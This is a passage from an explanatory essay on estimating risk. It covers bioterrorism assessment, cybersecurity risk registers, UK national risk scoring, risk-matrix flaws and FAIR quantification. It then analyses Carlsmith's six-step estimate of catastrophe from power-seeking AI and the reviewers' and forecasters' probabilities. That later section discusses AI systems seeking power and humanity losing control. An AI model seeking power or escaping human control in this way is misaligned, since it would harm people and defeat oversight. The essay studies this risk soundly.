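If the government strengthens its defences against type A and all the attackers switch to type B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%. The formula correctly described the past, since 24% of the recorded attacks were successful type A attacks. But it was a misleading guide to what would happen after the defences changed, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

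The three factors are still in use despite these objections. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 works on terrorism risk and finds that the field still defines risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Academies' *The Path Forward*, part of a 2010 review of DHS, recommends treating risk as a function of the three and taking the complexity of each seriously. The function need not be a product, so threat can depend on vulnerability, but analysts then have to work out how one affects the other.

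### The same problem in a rough estimate

For the two targets above, a rough decomposition estimate might multiply the 10% annual chance of an attack by $100 million of damage. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, the same total as the list gives without a defence. The estimate stays correct if attackers prefer B to A, because neither number depends on which target they choose. If the targets differed in value, using the damage at the most valuable one would give an upper bound whichever target attackers chose.

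The problem returns when the government wants to know what a defence is worth, because it then needs another factor for the share of the damage that the defence prevents. For protecting A, that share is 72% if attackers ignore the defence and zero if they all switch to B, so any single number for it includes an unstated assumption about how attackers react.

The 10% can also depend on how people react, without showing it. A rate taken from past attacks has the advantage of already reflecting how attackers responded to past defences. But it may stop applying when attacks become easier, because people who would never have tried before may start trying. The same concern applies to a 2025 estimate of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

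DHS told the committee that its analysts had allowed for the attackers' intelligence in their probabilities, so the attackers' reaction was hidden in those numbers too. The committee noted that the analysts would have had to think through the attackers' whole decision to do this properly, and it saw no sign that they had. Outsiders can hardly check thousands of probabilities, whereas anyone can try another value for a single factor. For example, if protecting A prevents 36% of the damage instead of 72%, it saves $3.6 million a year, less than the $5 million it costs.

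## Risk registers in cybersecurity and government

The bioterrorism model needed thousands of probabilities, but most companies and governments track their risks in a much simpler register. A register is a good way to make sure somebody deals with each risk, but its scores are a poor guide to which risks are largest or how much to spend on them. Replacing the scores with probabilities and amounts of money is better in principle, but there is little evidence that these predict actual losses.

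### One row, field by field

In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) fill in NIST's register template for an imaginary organisation. One of the five rows is about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Priority | 1 |
| Description | An outside attacker deploys ransomware, which makes the financial systems unavailable |
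| Category | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | 0.9 |
| Impact | 0.9 |
| Exposure | 80% (high) |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $3.7 million |
| Response | Segment the internal networks; improve the backup plans |
| Owner | A named employee, with a named backup |
| Status | Open |

The description states a cause, a target and a consequence. Quinn and colleagues warn against entries like "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse without more information. Their improved version describes a hurricane that floods the data centre and damages file servers, so the business is interrupted and loses revenue. The category lets managers group similar rows from different departments.

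"Mitigate" is one of four standard responses to a threat, along with accepting the risk, avoiding it and transferring part of it to someone else. In the same register, the organisation accepts the risk that a PC will be stolen from its reception area and spends $125,000 on insurance against a natural disaster that cuts its communications.

The exposure is the likelihood times the impact, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, rounded to 80%. The likelihood presumably means a 90% chance, but over an unknown period, and the impact has no unit. So the 80% is not a probability, and nobody can compare it with the response's $3.7 million cost.

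The comparison would be possible if the exposure were an expected loss, which is how a footnote in the same guidance defines it. If a successful attack cost $10 million and the 90% applied to one year, the exposure would be $9 million a year. If the attack cost $1 million, the exposure would be $900,000 a year, and the response would take four years to pay for itself even if it removed the risk completely.

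The sum of the exposures in the sample register wouldn't be useful either. One of the five rows is an opportunity, the savings from moving the personnel systems to the cloud, so a total would count those savings as a danger.

### How the UK scores national risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

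The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands. They cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The same score therefore means a yearly chance about 2.5 times as high for an attack as for an accident:

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
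|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |

The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic (5) and depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A scenario that is catastrophic in one dimension can therefore score the same as one that is catastrophic in all seven. A pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, as does a failure of the water supply.

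Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* also describes review groups that help to resolve inconsistencies between the impact scores of different risks. Even with these checks, adding up the scores wouldn't give an estimate of the country's total risk, because each likelihood applies to one bad scenario and leaves out milder, more frequent versions of the same hazard.

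AI has no score on this scale. The government calls it a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses chronic risks separately. Officials responsible for the other, "acute" risks must show how AI affects those risks. For example, the guide says AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out. One of the new acute risks in 2026 is a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises a scenario in which malware makes a water company lose control of its systems, and recovery could take several months.

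In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That category suits gradual effects, such as those on jobs, but it seems a poor fit for a sudden loss of control. Such an event would meet the guide's definition of an acute risk, which is a discrete event that requires an emergency response.

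### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

The UK register plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In many matrices, each cell also has a colour, such as green for low risks, yellow for medium and red for high. In 2008 Tony Cox, the critic of the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, proved that such a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

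The blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the proof, which defines risk as probability times impact. Points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher impact must go with a lower probability. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so one of these curves crosses any border between a green cell and a red one. Points just above the curve in the green cell have a higher risk than points just below it in the red cell.

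The same argument applies to any two neighbouring cells with different ratings. Putting yellow cells between red and green ones can stop people who use the matrix from confusing the largest risks with the smallest, but it creates the same problem at the borders of the yellow cells.

Suppose a risk matrix rates probabilities above 50% and losses above $5 million as high. A risk is high if its probability and loss are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

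| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $0.5 million | Medium | $350,000 |
| B | 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1,400,000 |
| C | 10% | $6.5 million | Medium | $650,000 |

The matrix ranks B last, although its expected loss is four times that of A and more than twice that of C. These risks follow a pattern that Cox used, in which the probability falls steadily as the loss grows. Here the probability is always 0.75 minus the loss, with losses measured as a share of $10 million. Every medium risk that fits this formula has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so tossing a coin would be a better way to choose between a medium and a low risk than using the matrix.

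Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats a less artificial example from Cox's work. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ounce counts as negligible damage, so the first leak comes out as medium and the second as high. Yet the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the second. (The matrix could still be right if ten pounds at once does more than ten times the damage of one pound, for example because it is more likely to catch fire.)

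Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for reversals in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, the condition in which Cox expected matrices to do worst. Even so, the researchers found no reversal between low and medium risks in the real data, and found one only after adding generated data points. However, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Poor resolution may therefore be the more common problem in practice, although 12 infections are few and the severity values were the researchers' own judgements.

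Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Making the colours more consistent doesn't fix this. The only colouring of a 3 × 3 matrix that satisfies all his consistency conditions has green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell and yellow elsewhere. If the rows divide probability into equal thirds, a 30% chance and a one-in-a-million chance of the worst possible loss are both green. The UK's bands separate small probabilities much better because each is about five times as high as the one below. But lines of equal risk still slope across the cells on such a scale, so reversals remain possible.

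### Why scores don't add up

A score of 4 ranks above a score of 2, but doesn't necessarily represent twice as much. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because it gives the order of the scores but not the distances between them. Krisper notes that addition and multiplication are undefined on ordinal scales, though risk assessors routinely do both.

Relabeling the scale can change which of two risks scores higher, even when the risks themselves stay the same. Suppose risk X has the highest of five likelihood levels and the lowest impact level, while risk Y has the third likelihood level and the second impact level. With the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, X scores 5 × 1 = 5 and Y scores 3 × 2 = 6. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Krisper lists as another common choice, X scores 16 × 1 = 16 and Y scores 4 × 2 = 8.

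Adding up scores has the same problem. According to an international standard on risk assessment quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, users of a matrix can't say how many low risks equal a medium one. A company with forty low risks and one high risk therefore can't tell from the scores where most of its expected loss comes from.

A risk score also doesn't show whether a control is worth buying. If a $200,000 control lowers a score from 12 to 8, the company has paid $50,000 a point, but a point has no fixed dollar value. Moving a risk down one likelihood level could save a few hundred dollars or several million, depending on the impact.

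Small disagreements about scores can also change how much development work a component needs. In Krisper's example from car safety, one exposure level covers situations that arise a few times a year and the next covers those that arise once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. A lower score in a borderline case can move a component into a less demanding safety class, which according to Krisper halves the development effort.

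People also tend to use only part of the scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by the consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of the answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If that held independently for likelihood and impact, over half of all risks would score 9, 12 or 16.

### From scores to dollars

Hubbard and Richard Seiersen propose replacing the coloured cells with a yearly probability and a 90% range for the loss. In the quantitative approach Krisper describes, a Monte Carlo simulation then combines these estimates into a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing at least any given amount. On a sample curve from Quinn and colleagues, an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Its managers can decide whether to accept that risk, which they couldn't do if it were only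 rated "high".

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a standard way to quantify cybersecurity risk. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) splits risk into loss event frequency (how often a loss happens) and loss magnitude (how much it costs). Frequency depends on how often attackers try and on susceptibility, the share of attempts that succeed. Magnitude consists of primary losses, such as repairs, and secondary losses, such as fines and lawsuits.

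An imaginary company might estimate the ransomware row like this:

| Factor | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 2 | 0.5–8 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 6% | 2–18% |
| Primary loss per successful attack | $1.5 million | $0.5–4.5 million |
| Secondary loss per successful attack | $1 million | $0.1–10 million |

The medians give 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 successful attacks a year at $2.5 million each, or a loss of $300,000 a year. If the factors are lognormal and independent, the means give an expected loss of about $970,000 a year, more than half of it from secondary losses. The company has about a 17% chance of at least one successful attack in a year and about a 5% chance of losing more than $5 million. In Hubbard and Seiersen's shorter format, the row would contain a probability of 17% and a loss of $1–12 million.

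The row is now a small rough decomposition estimate, so it can be used to judge the $3.7 million response from NIST's example. If the response cuts the share of successful attacks by two thirds, it saves about $650,000 a year and pays for itself in just under six years. Someone who used the medians would expect to save only $200,000 a year and wait more than 18 years, so the choice of average could easily decide whether the company pays for the response. Both figures assume that attackers don't change their methods, an assumption that was the main problem with the bioterrorism assessment.

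FAIR also has a rule for when to stop splitting, which keeps the number of guesses down. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), analysts work from the top down. They can split the frequency of attempts into how often attackers come into contact with a system and how likely they are to act, but they need to do so only if a control would affect one of those factors or a decision-maker asks for them.

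Numbers also make it possible to spot some mistakes that a color rating would hide. In a textbook example from Boise State University's *Module 5*, a company faces 10 attempted attacks a week. Its router blocks 7 of them, and each of the other 3 costs $10,000. A $15,000 firewall would stop 80% of those, saving $24,000. Because the attacks are weekly, the saving recurs every week and comes to about $1.2 million a year, so the firewall would pay for itself within five days. A company with such losses would probably have bought one long ago, so at least one of the inputs is likely to be wrong.

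A company without its own records may have to use outside data. In *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, Lefler models ransomware at a small or mid-sized financial technology firm, taking the frequency of attacks from a Verizon report and their cost from an IBM report. In 100,000 simulated trials, the yearly loss exceeded $14.9 million in 5% of cases and $28.6 million in 1%. These figures depend heavily on how closely the firm resembles the companies in the two reports and on the assumed shape of the distribution.

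### Do registers or FAIR improve decisions?

The best test would follow many organisations for years, some with scored registers and some with quantified ones, and compare their losses. A 2009 article by Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson, hosted by the software company Lumivero, explains why such tests matter. It cites the decision scientist Robert Clemen, who distinguished methods that improve outcomes from methods that merely satisfy their users. Clemen found virtually no research comparing the outcomes of decision analysis with those of other methods.

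People can be satisfied with a method that doesn't improve their decisions. In a 2007 study that Hubbard and Samuelson describe, teams chose which students a college should admit. The teams that used software for a popular method of weighing several criteria chose no better than the others, and in some cases worse, but were happier with the results.

The article's most direct evidence for quantified methods comes from NASA. Over more than a hundred missions, Monte Carlo simulations and models based on past missions forecast costs, delays and failures better than scientists and engineers who used ordinal scores. But the analysts also had historical data and training in estimating probabilities, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The article cites Hubbard's own book for this result, and he runs a consultancy that works on such methods. Cybersecurity is probably harder to forecast than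 spaceflight because attackers adapt.

There is good experimental evidence on how well people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, using the likelihood bands from the UK register. Participants compared imaginary flood risks shown either on a matrix or in a short text. The matrix was not always better than the text. People understood it better when the labels on the axes rose as steeply as the risks, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. This suggests that readers tend to treat the steps from 1 to 5 as equal. The experiments don't show whether a government with a matrix prepares better for floods.

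None of this shows that a FAIR estimate predicts a company's losses. A single company can hardly check its own estimate, because serious losses are too rare. If a company forecasts a 10% yearly chance of a major breach when the true chance is 20%, it would need about 85 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. An insurer with 85 similar clients could do this in one year if their breaches were independent, but they may not be, because one flaw in widely used software could affect many clients at once.

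Firms now sell dollar estimates for the AI entries in companies' registers, which have even fewer past losses to draw on. These sales are a sign of demand for the estimates but little evidence that they are accurate.

### Owners and unfinished work

People who defend registers and matrices mostly value them for other reasons. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, says matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and presenting data, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a comment on the Eight to Late post about Cox's theorem, Glen Alleman describes how a crewed spaceflight programme used matrices. Engineers defined the five levels of each axis in specific technical terms for each type of risk, and a board reviewed the results and added the necessary work to the project's master schedule.

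An expected loss of $970,000 can justify a budget, but someone still has to be assigned to test the backups. In the guidance by Quinn and colleagues, every row of the register has an owner who is accountable for choosing a response and checking that it still works. The status field shows which risks remain open. Quinn and colleagues also suggest reviewing the register every year, archiving risks that no longer matter and checking whether any archived ones have come back.

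This is a strong argument for keeping a register, but it offers little support for colour-coded ratings. The company in the FAIR example could put probabilities and dollar ranges in the likelihood and impact columns without changing the owners, deadlines or responses. Quinn and colleagues also prefer quantitative methods, but accept that they aren't always possible.

A risk's owner may also distort its rating, setting it too high to win a larger budget or too low to show progress. Having someone else estimate the largest risks independently is a sensible precaution, especially when the owner also chooses the response and reports whether it worked.

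## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so the chance of this can't be estimated from past cases, as ransomware losses partly can. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six steps and estimated about a 5% chance that it would happen by 2070. Other people who used his steps got totals between 0.00002% and 77%. These totals differ too much to settle how large the risk is, so the method is more useful for finding out where people disagree.

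### The six premises

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

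| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
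| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one. He thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve much of this, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the remaining problems. But if premises 2 and 3 are true, he expects the less responsible developers to deploy dangerous systems anyway and to put pressure on the others, so he puts premise 4 at 65%. Damage of $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the loss of all human power in premise 5.

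Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Earlier arrival of APS systems can't fully explain the change. Setting premise 1 to 100%, which looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2021, gives only 7.9%, and setting premise 2 to 100% as well gives 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about the later steps or about routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

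His latest statement is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), from November 2025, when he left for the AI company Anthropic. He gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. This sounds like his 2022 estimate, but it has no deadline and doesn't depend on the six premises, so we can't tell whether his view has changed.

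### Twelve reviewers and a team of forecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The table shows their answers in percent.

| Reviewer | 1. APS systems | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 (premises 4–6 together) | over 77 |
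| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
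| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. Two of Thorstad's answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5, account for most of that gap. With Carlsmith's 40% for both, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. Without the two lowest reviewers, the highest total is still about 190 times the lowest, although answers for any single premise differ by at most a factor of ten. Moderate disagreements over several premises can multiply into a very large one when the same people give higher probabilities for most of them.

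The median of the reviewers' twelve totals is about 3% and the mean is about 17%. Anyone who wants a single number has to choose between them, and this choice matters more than most of the arguments about individual premises.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a shorter version of the estimate from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gives its three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His answers are higher by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.8, so no single premise explains the gap. He expects alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend) to be hard enough, though not extraordinarily hard, that nobody manages it between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment.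 Carlsmith replied that he gives more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate points, such as easier alignment, slower progress and a more competent response, and that these doubts add up.

Others reached estimates close to Carlsmith's. According to the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah chose his own probabilities for the steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

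The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. When they estimated the overall probability of catastrophe directly, they put it at 1%.

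Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, because he hadn't found most of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and because their record on questions about the distant future is less well proven. He also points out that premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting may not help much. That is a fair point, but even with his 95% for premise 6, the superforecasters' numbers would multiply to only 0.5%.

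The answers to the individual steps are more informative than the totals. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't exist by 2070, but would be quite dangerous if they did. The anonymous reviewer expects the systems to exist, but also expects people to prevent major damage. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's estimate should rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to only 2.5%.

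### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, because splitting a forecast into stages tends to lower the final probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which makes his overall chance at most 0.5⁶, or about 2%.

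By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. That gap is better evidence that Silver's 2% estimate was wrong than the nomination itself, since unlikely things sometimes happen. If Trump could win the first four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and Silver should have allowed for that in his probabilities for the last two.

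Yudkowsky and Arbital describe three faults in multi-step estimates. People multiply the steps' probabilities without properly conditioning each one on the earlier steps, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, and they leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's estimate can be checked for each fault.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI carelessly, and that this affects premises 3, 4 and 5:

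| Premise | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Hard to align | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 4. Major damage | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5. Loss of power | 10% | 70% | 40% |

The averages for premises 3, 4 and 5 are exactly Carlsmith's numbers, and multiplying them by the probabilities of his other three premises gives 5.1%. But the total is 0.2% in the careful world and 21.8% in the careless one, so the correct answer is their average, 11%. If premise 3 is true, the world is probably careless, which should raise the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 84%. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of premise 5 should rise from 40% to 66%. Multiplying 40%, 84% and 66% by the probabilities of the other three premises also gives 11%.

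This mistake could therefore halve the estimate, but it is unclear whether Carlsmith made it. He writes that premise 4 is much more likely if premises 2 and 3 are true, so he was at least trying to take the earlier steps into account. He also concedes that doing this adequately may be difficult.

Reluctance to assign probabilities near 100% lowers the final estimate most in long chains. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, gives the example of a claim with a true probability of 90% that is split into 24 steps. Assigning a cautious 95% to each step gives only 29% for the whole claim. To reach 90%, each step would need about 99.6%, which few people would be willing to assign.

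The same caution also keeps people away from 0% on Carlsmith's six steps. Suppose reviewers shrink every probability towards 50% by taking the square root of its odds, so that true odds of 16 to 1 (94%) become 4 to 1 (80%). Squaring the odds of every answer undoes this. Carlsmith's total hardly changes, from 5.1% to 5.3%, because his two answers of 40% fall while the other four rise. Lifland gave high probabilities throughout, and his total rises from 30% to 64%. Garfinkel's falls from 0.4% to 0.03%. So caution lowers the totals of people who think most steps are likely, can raise those of sceptics, and makes reviewers seem to disagree less than they do.

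Carlsmith accepts that his chain of premises leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He adds one or two percentage points for these routes, which implies a 1–2% chance of catastrophe in the 95% of futures where at least one premise is false. If that chance were 5%, his total would be almost 10%. The correction seems too small to explain Soares's 77%, but it could easily double the original estimate.

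### Is multiplying the mistake?

Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use this style of reasoning at all goes too far, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* jokingly calls the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares have found real errors, but says they come from people misusing the rule, either by treating optional stages as necessary or by failing to imagine what they would have learned if the earlier stages had come true.

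Carlsmith argues that an argument with few premises, or a direct forecast, can hide how many things have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. But a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He tested whether the number of premises mattered by comparing his totals from six premises (5.1%) and three (4.6%). This is a weak test because he already knew his six-premise total when he made the three-premise estimate.

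Whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival matters at least as much as how many there are. Soares and Lifland both objected that Carlsmith's report lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe, when it could list what must go right for humanity to survive. A cautious person might give 80% to every step of any six-step chain. The risk is then 0.8⁶, or 26%, if the steps lead to catastrophe, but 74% if they lead to survival, because 26% is then the chance of surviving. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this reverse framing, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it look too likely.

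The dialogue also applies the same objection to people who think catastrophe is likely. One character argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that people can't get all of them right on the first try. The other asks why this isn't a multiple-stage fallacy too. Someone could have "proved" in the same way that AI would never make attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds and colours right. Those problems turned out to be related, and progress on one helped with the others. We can't tell from either chain whether the problems of controlling powerful AI are related in this way.

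If multiplying step probabilities biases estimates downwards, the products should be lower than the totals people give directly. The available comparisons mostly fit this. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but the overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with a direct estimate of 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people to give both kinds of estimate on the assumption that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. Their combined answers multiplied to 18.7%, compared with 23.2% when they estimated the total directly. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

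These gaps don't show which number is closer to the truth. Direct estimates can include routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out, and the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Apart from the superforecasters' factor of five, the gaps are small compared with the disagreement between people.

### Bates's 1.6%

Bates's main result was a 1.6% risk, much lower than either 18.7% or 23.2%. A program drew one respondent's answer at random for each of six steps, which differed slightly from Carlsmith's, and multiplied the answers. It repeated this 5,000 times, each time with new draws, and the 1.6% summarises the results. Bates argued that people had overestimated the danger because they ignored how uncertain each step was.

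The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when rough estimates suggest there should be many. Those estimates multiply factors that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the average number of civilisations can be huge even if we are probably alone. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we will never find anyone.

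This reasoning doesn't apply to AI risk. In the Fermi paradox, the product is a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely that number is to be zero, whereas Bates's product is already a probability. For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, the overall chance is the average of the possible probabilities, however widely they are spread.

Bates's random draws are independent, so the average product equals the product of the average answers. For example, if each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. The 500 draws in the bioterrorism assessment were unnecessary for the same reason.

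Bates instead used the geometric mean of the odds, converting each probability to odds, taking their geometric mean and converting the result back to a probability. For the four products above, this gives 12.5%, half the true rate on the 400 planets. It is the wrong way to average over different worlds that we might be living in, which is how Bates interprets the simulations. It may be reasonable for combining several people's opinions about one event, as forecasters sometimes do.

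The survey data confirm that the low figure of 1.6% comes from the averaging rule. With ordinary averages, the answers to the six questions multiply to 9.74%, and the 5,000 simulated products have a mean of 9.65%. Bates attributes the small difference to missing answers. The 18.7% and the 1.6% both use geometric means of odds, but Bates averaged the answers to each question before multiplying to get the first, and averaged the simulated products to get the second. The order of these steps changes the result under that rule, but not with an ordinary average of independent draws.

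The geometric mean also gives great weight to a few very low answers. When Bates reran the model without the lowest 10% of answers, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Another problem is that the random draws combine one person's view of alignment with another person's view of whether humans could regain control. Bates admits that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers answered all six questions, and the average of their nine products is 11.2%. Averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying, which is what random mixing amounts to, gives only 5.6%, because the mixing breaks up the consistently worried views of people like Kokotajlo and Lifland. Nine people is a small sample, and some of them may be worried about everything for no good reason, but a simulation shouldn't remove that pattern by accident.

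Bates's other headline claim is that we probably live in a world with less than a 3% risk. This claim does not depend on the geometric mean. Just over half of the simulated products were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%. But this distribution shows how much the respondents disagree, not how risk varies between possible worlds. The survey would record the same answer from a respondent who says 50% because they think alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and from one who says 50% because they think everything depends on luck.

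Still, the spread can matter for decisions. If a 10% risk reflects uncertainty about whether we are in a low-risk world or a very dangerous one, it would be very valuable to find out which. Bates recommends spending more on this question, starting with whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, one of the questions that best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones.

### Using the steps to find better questions

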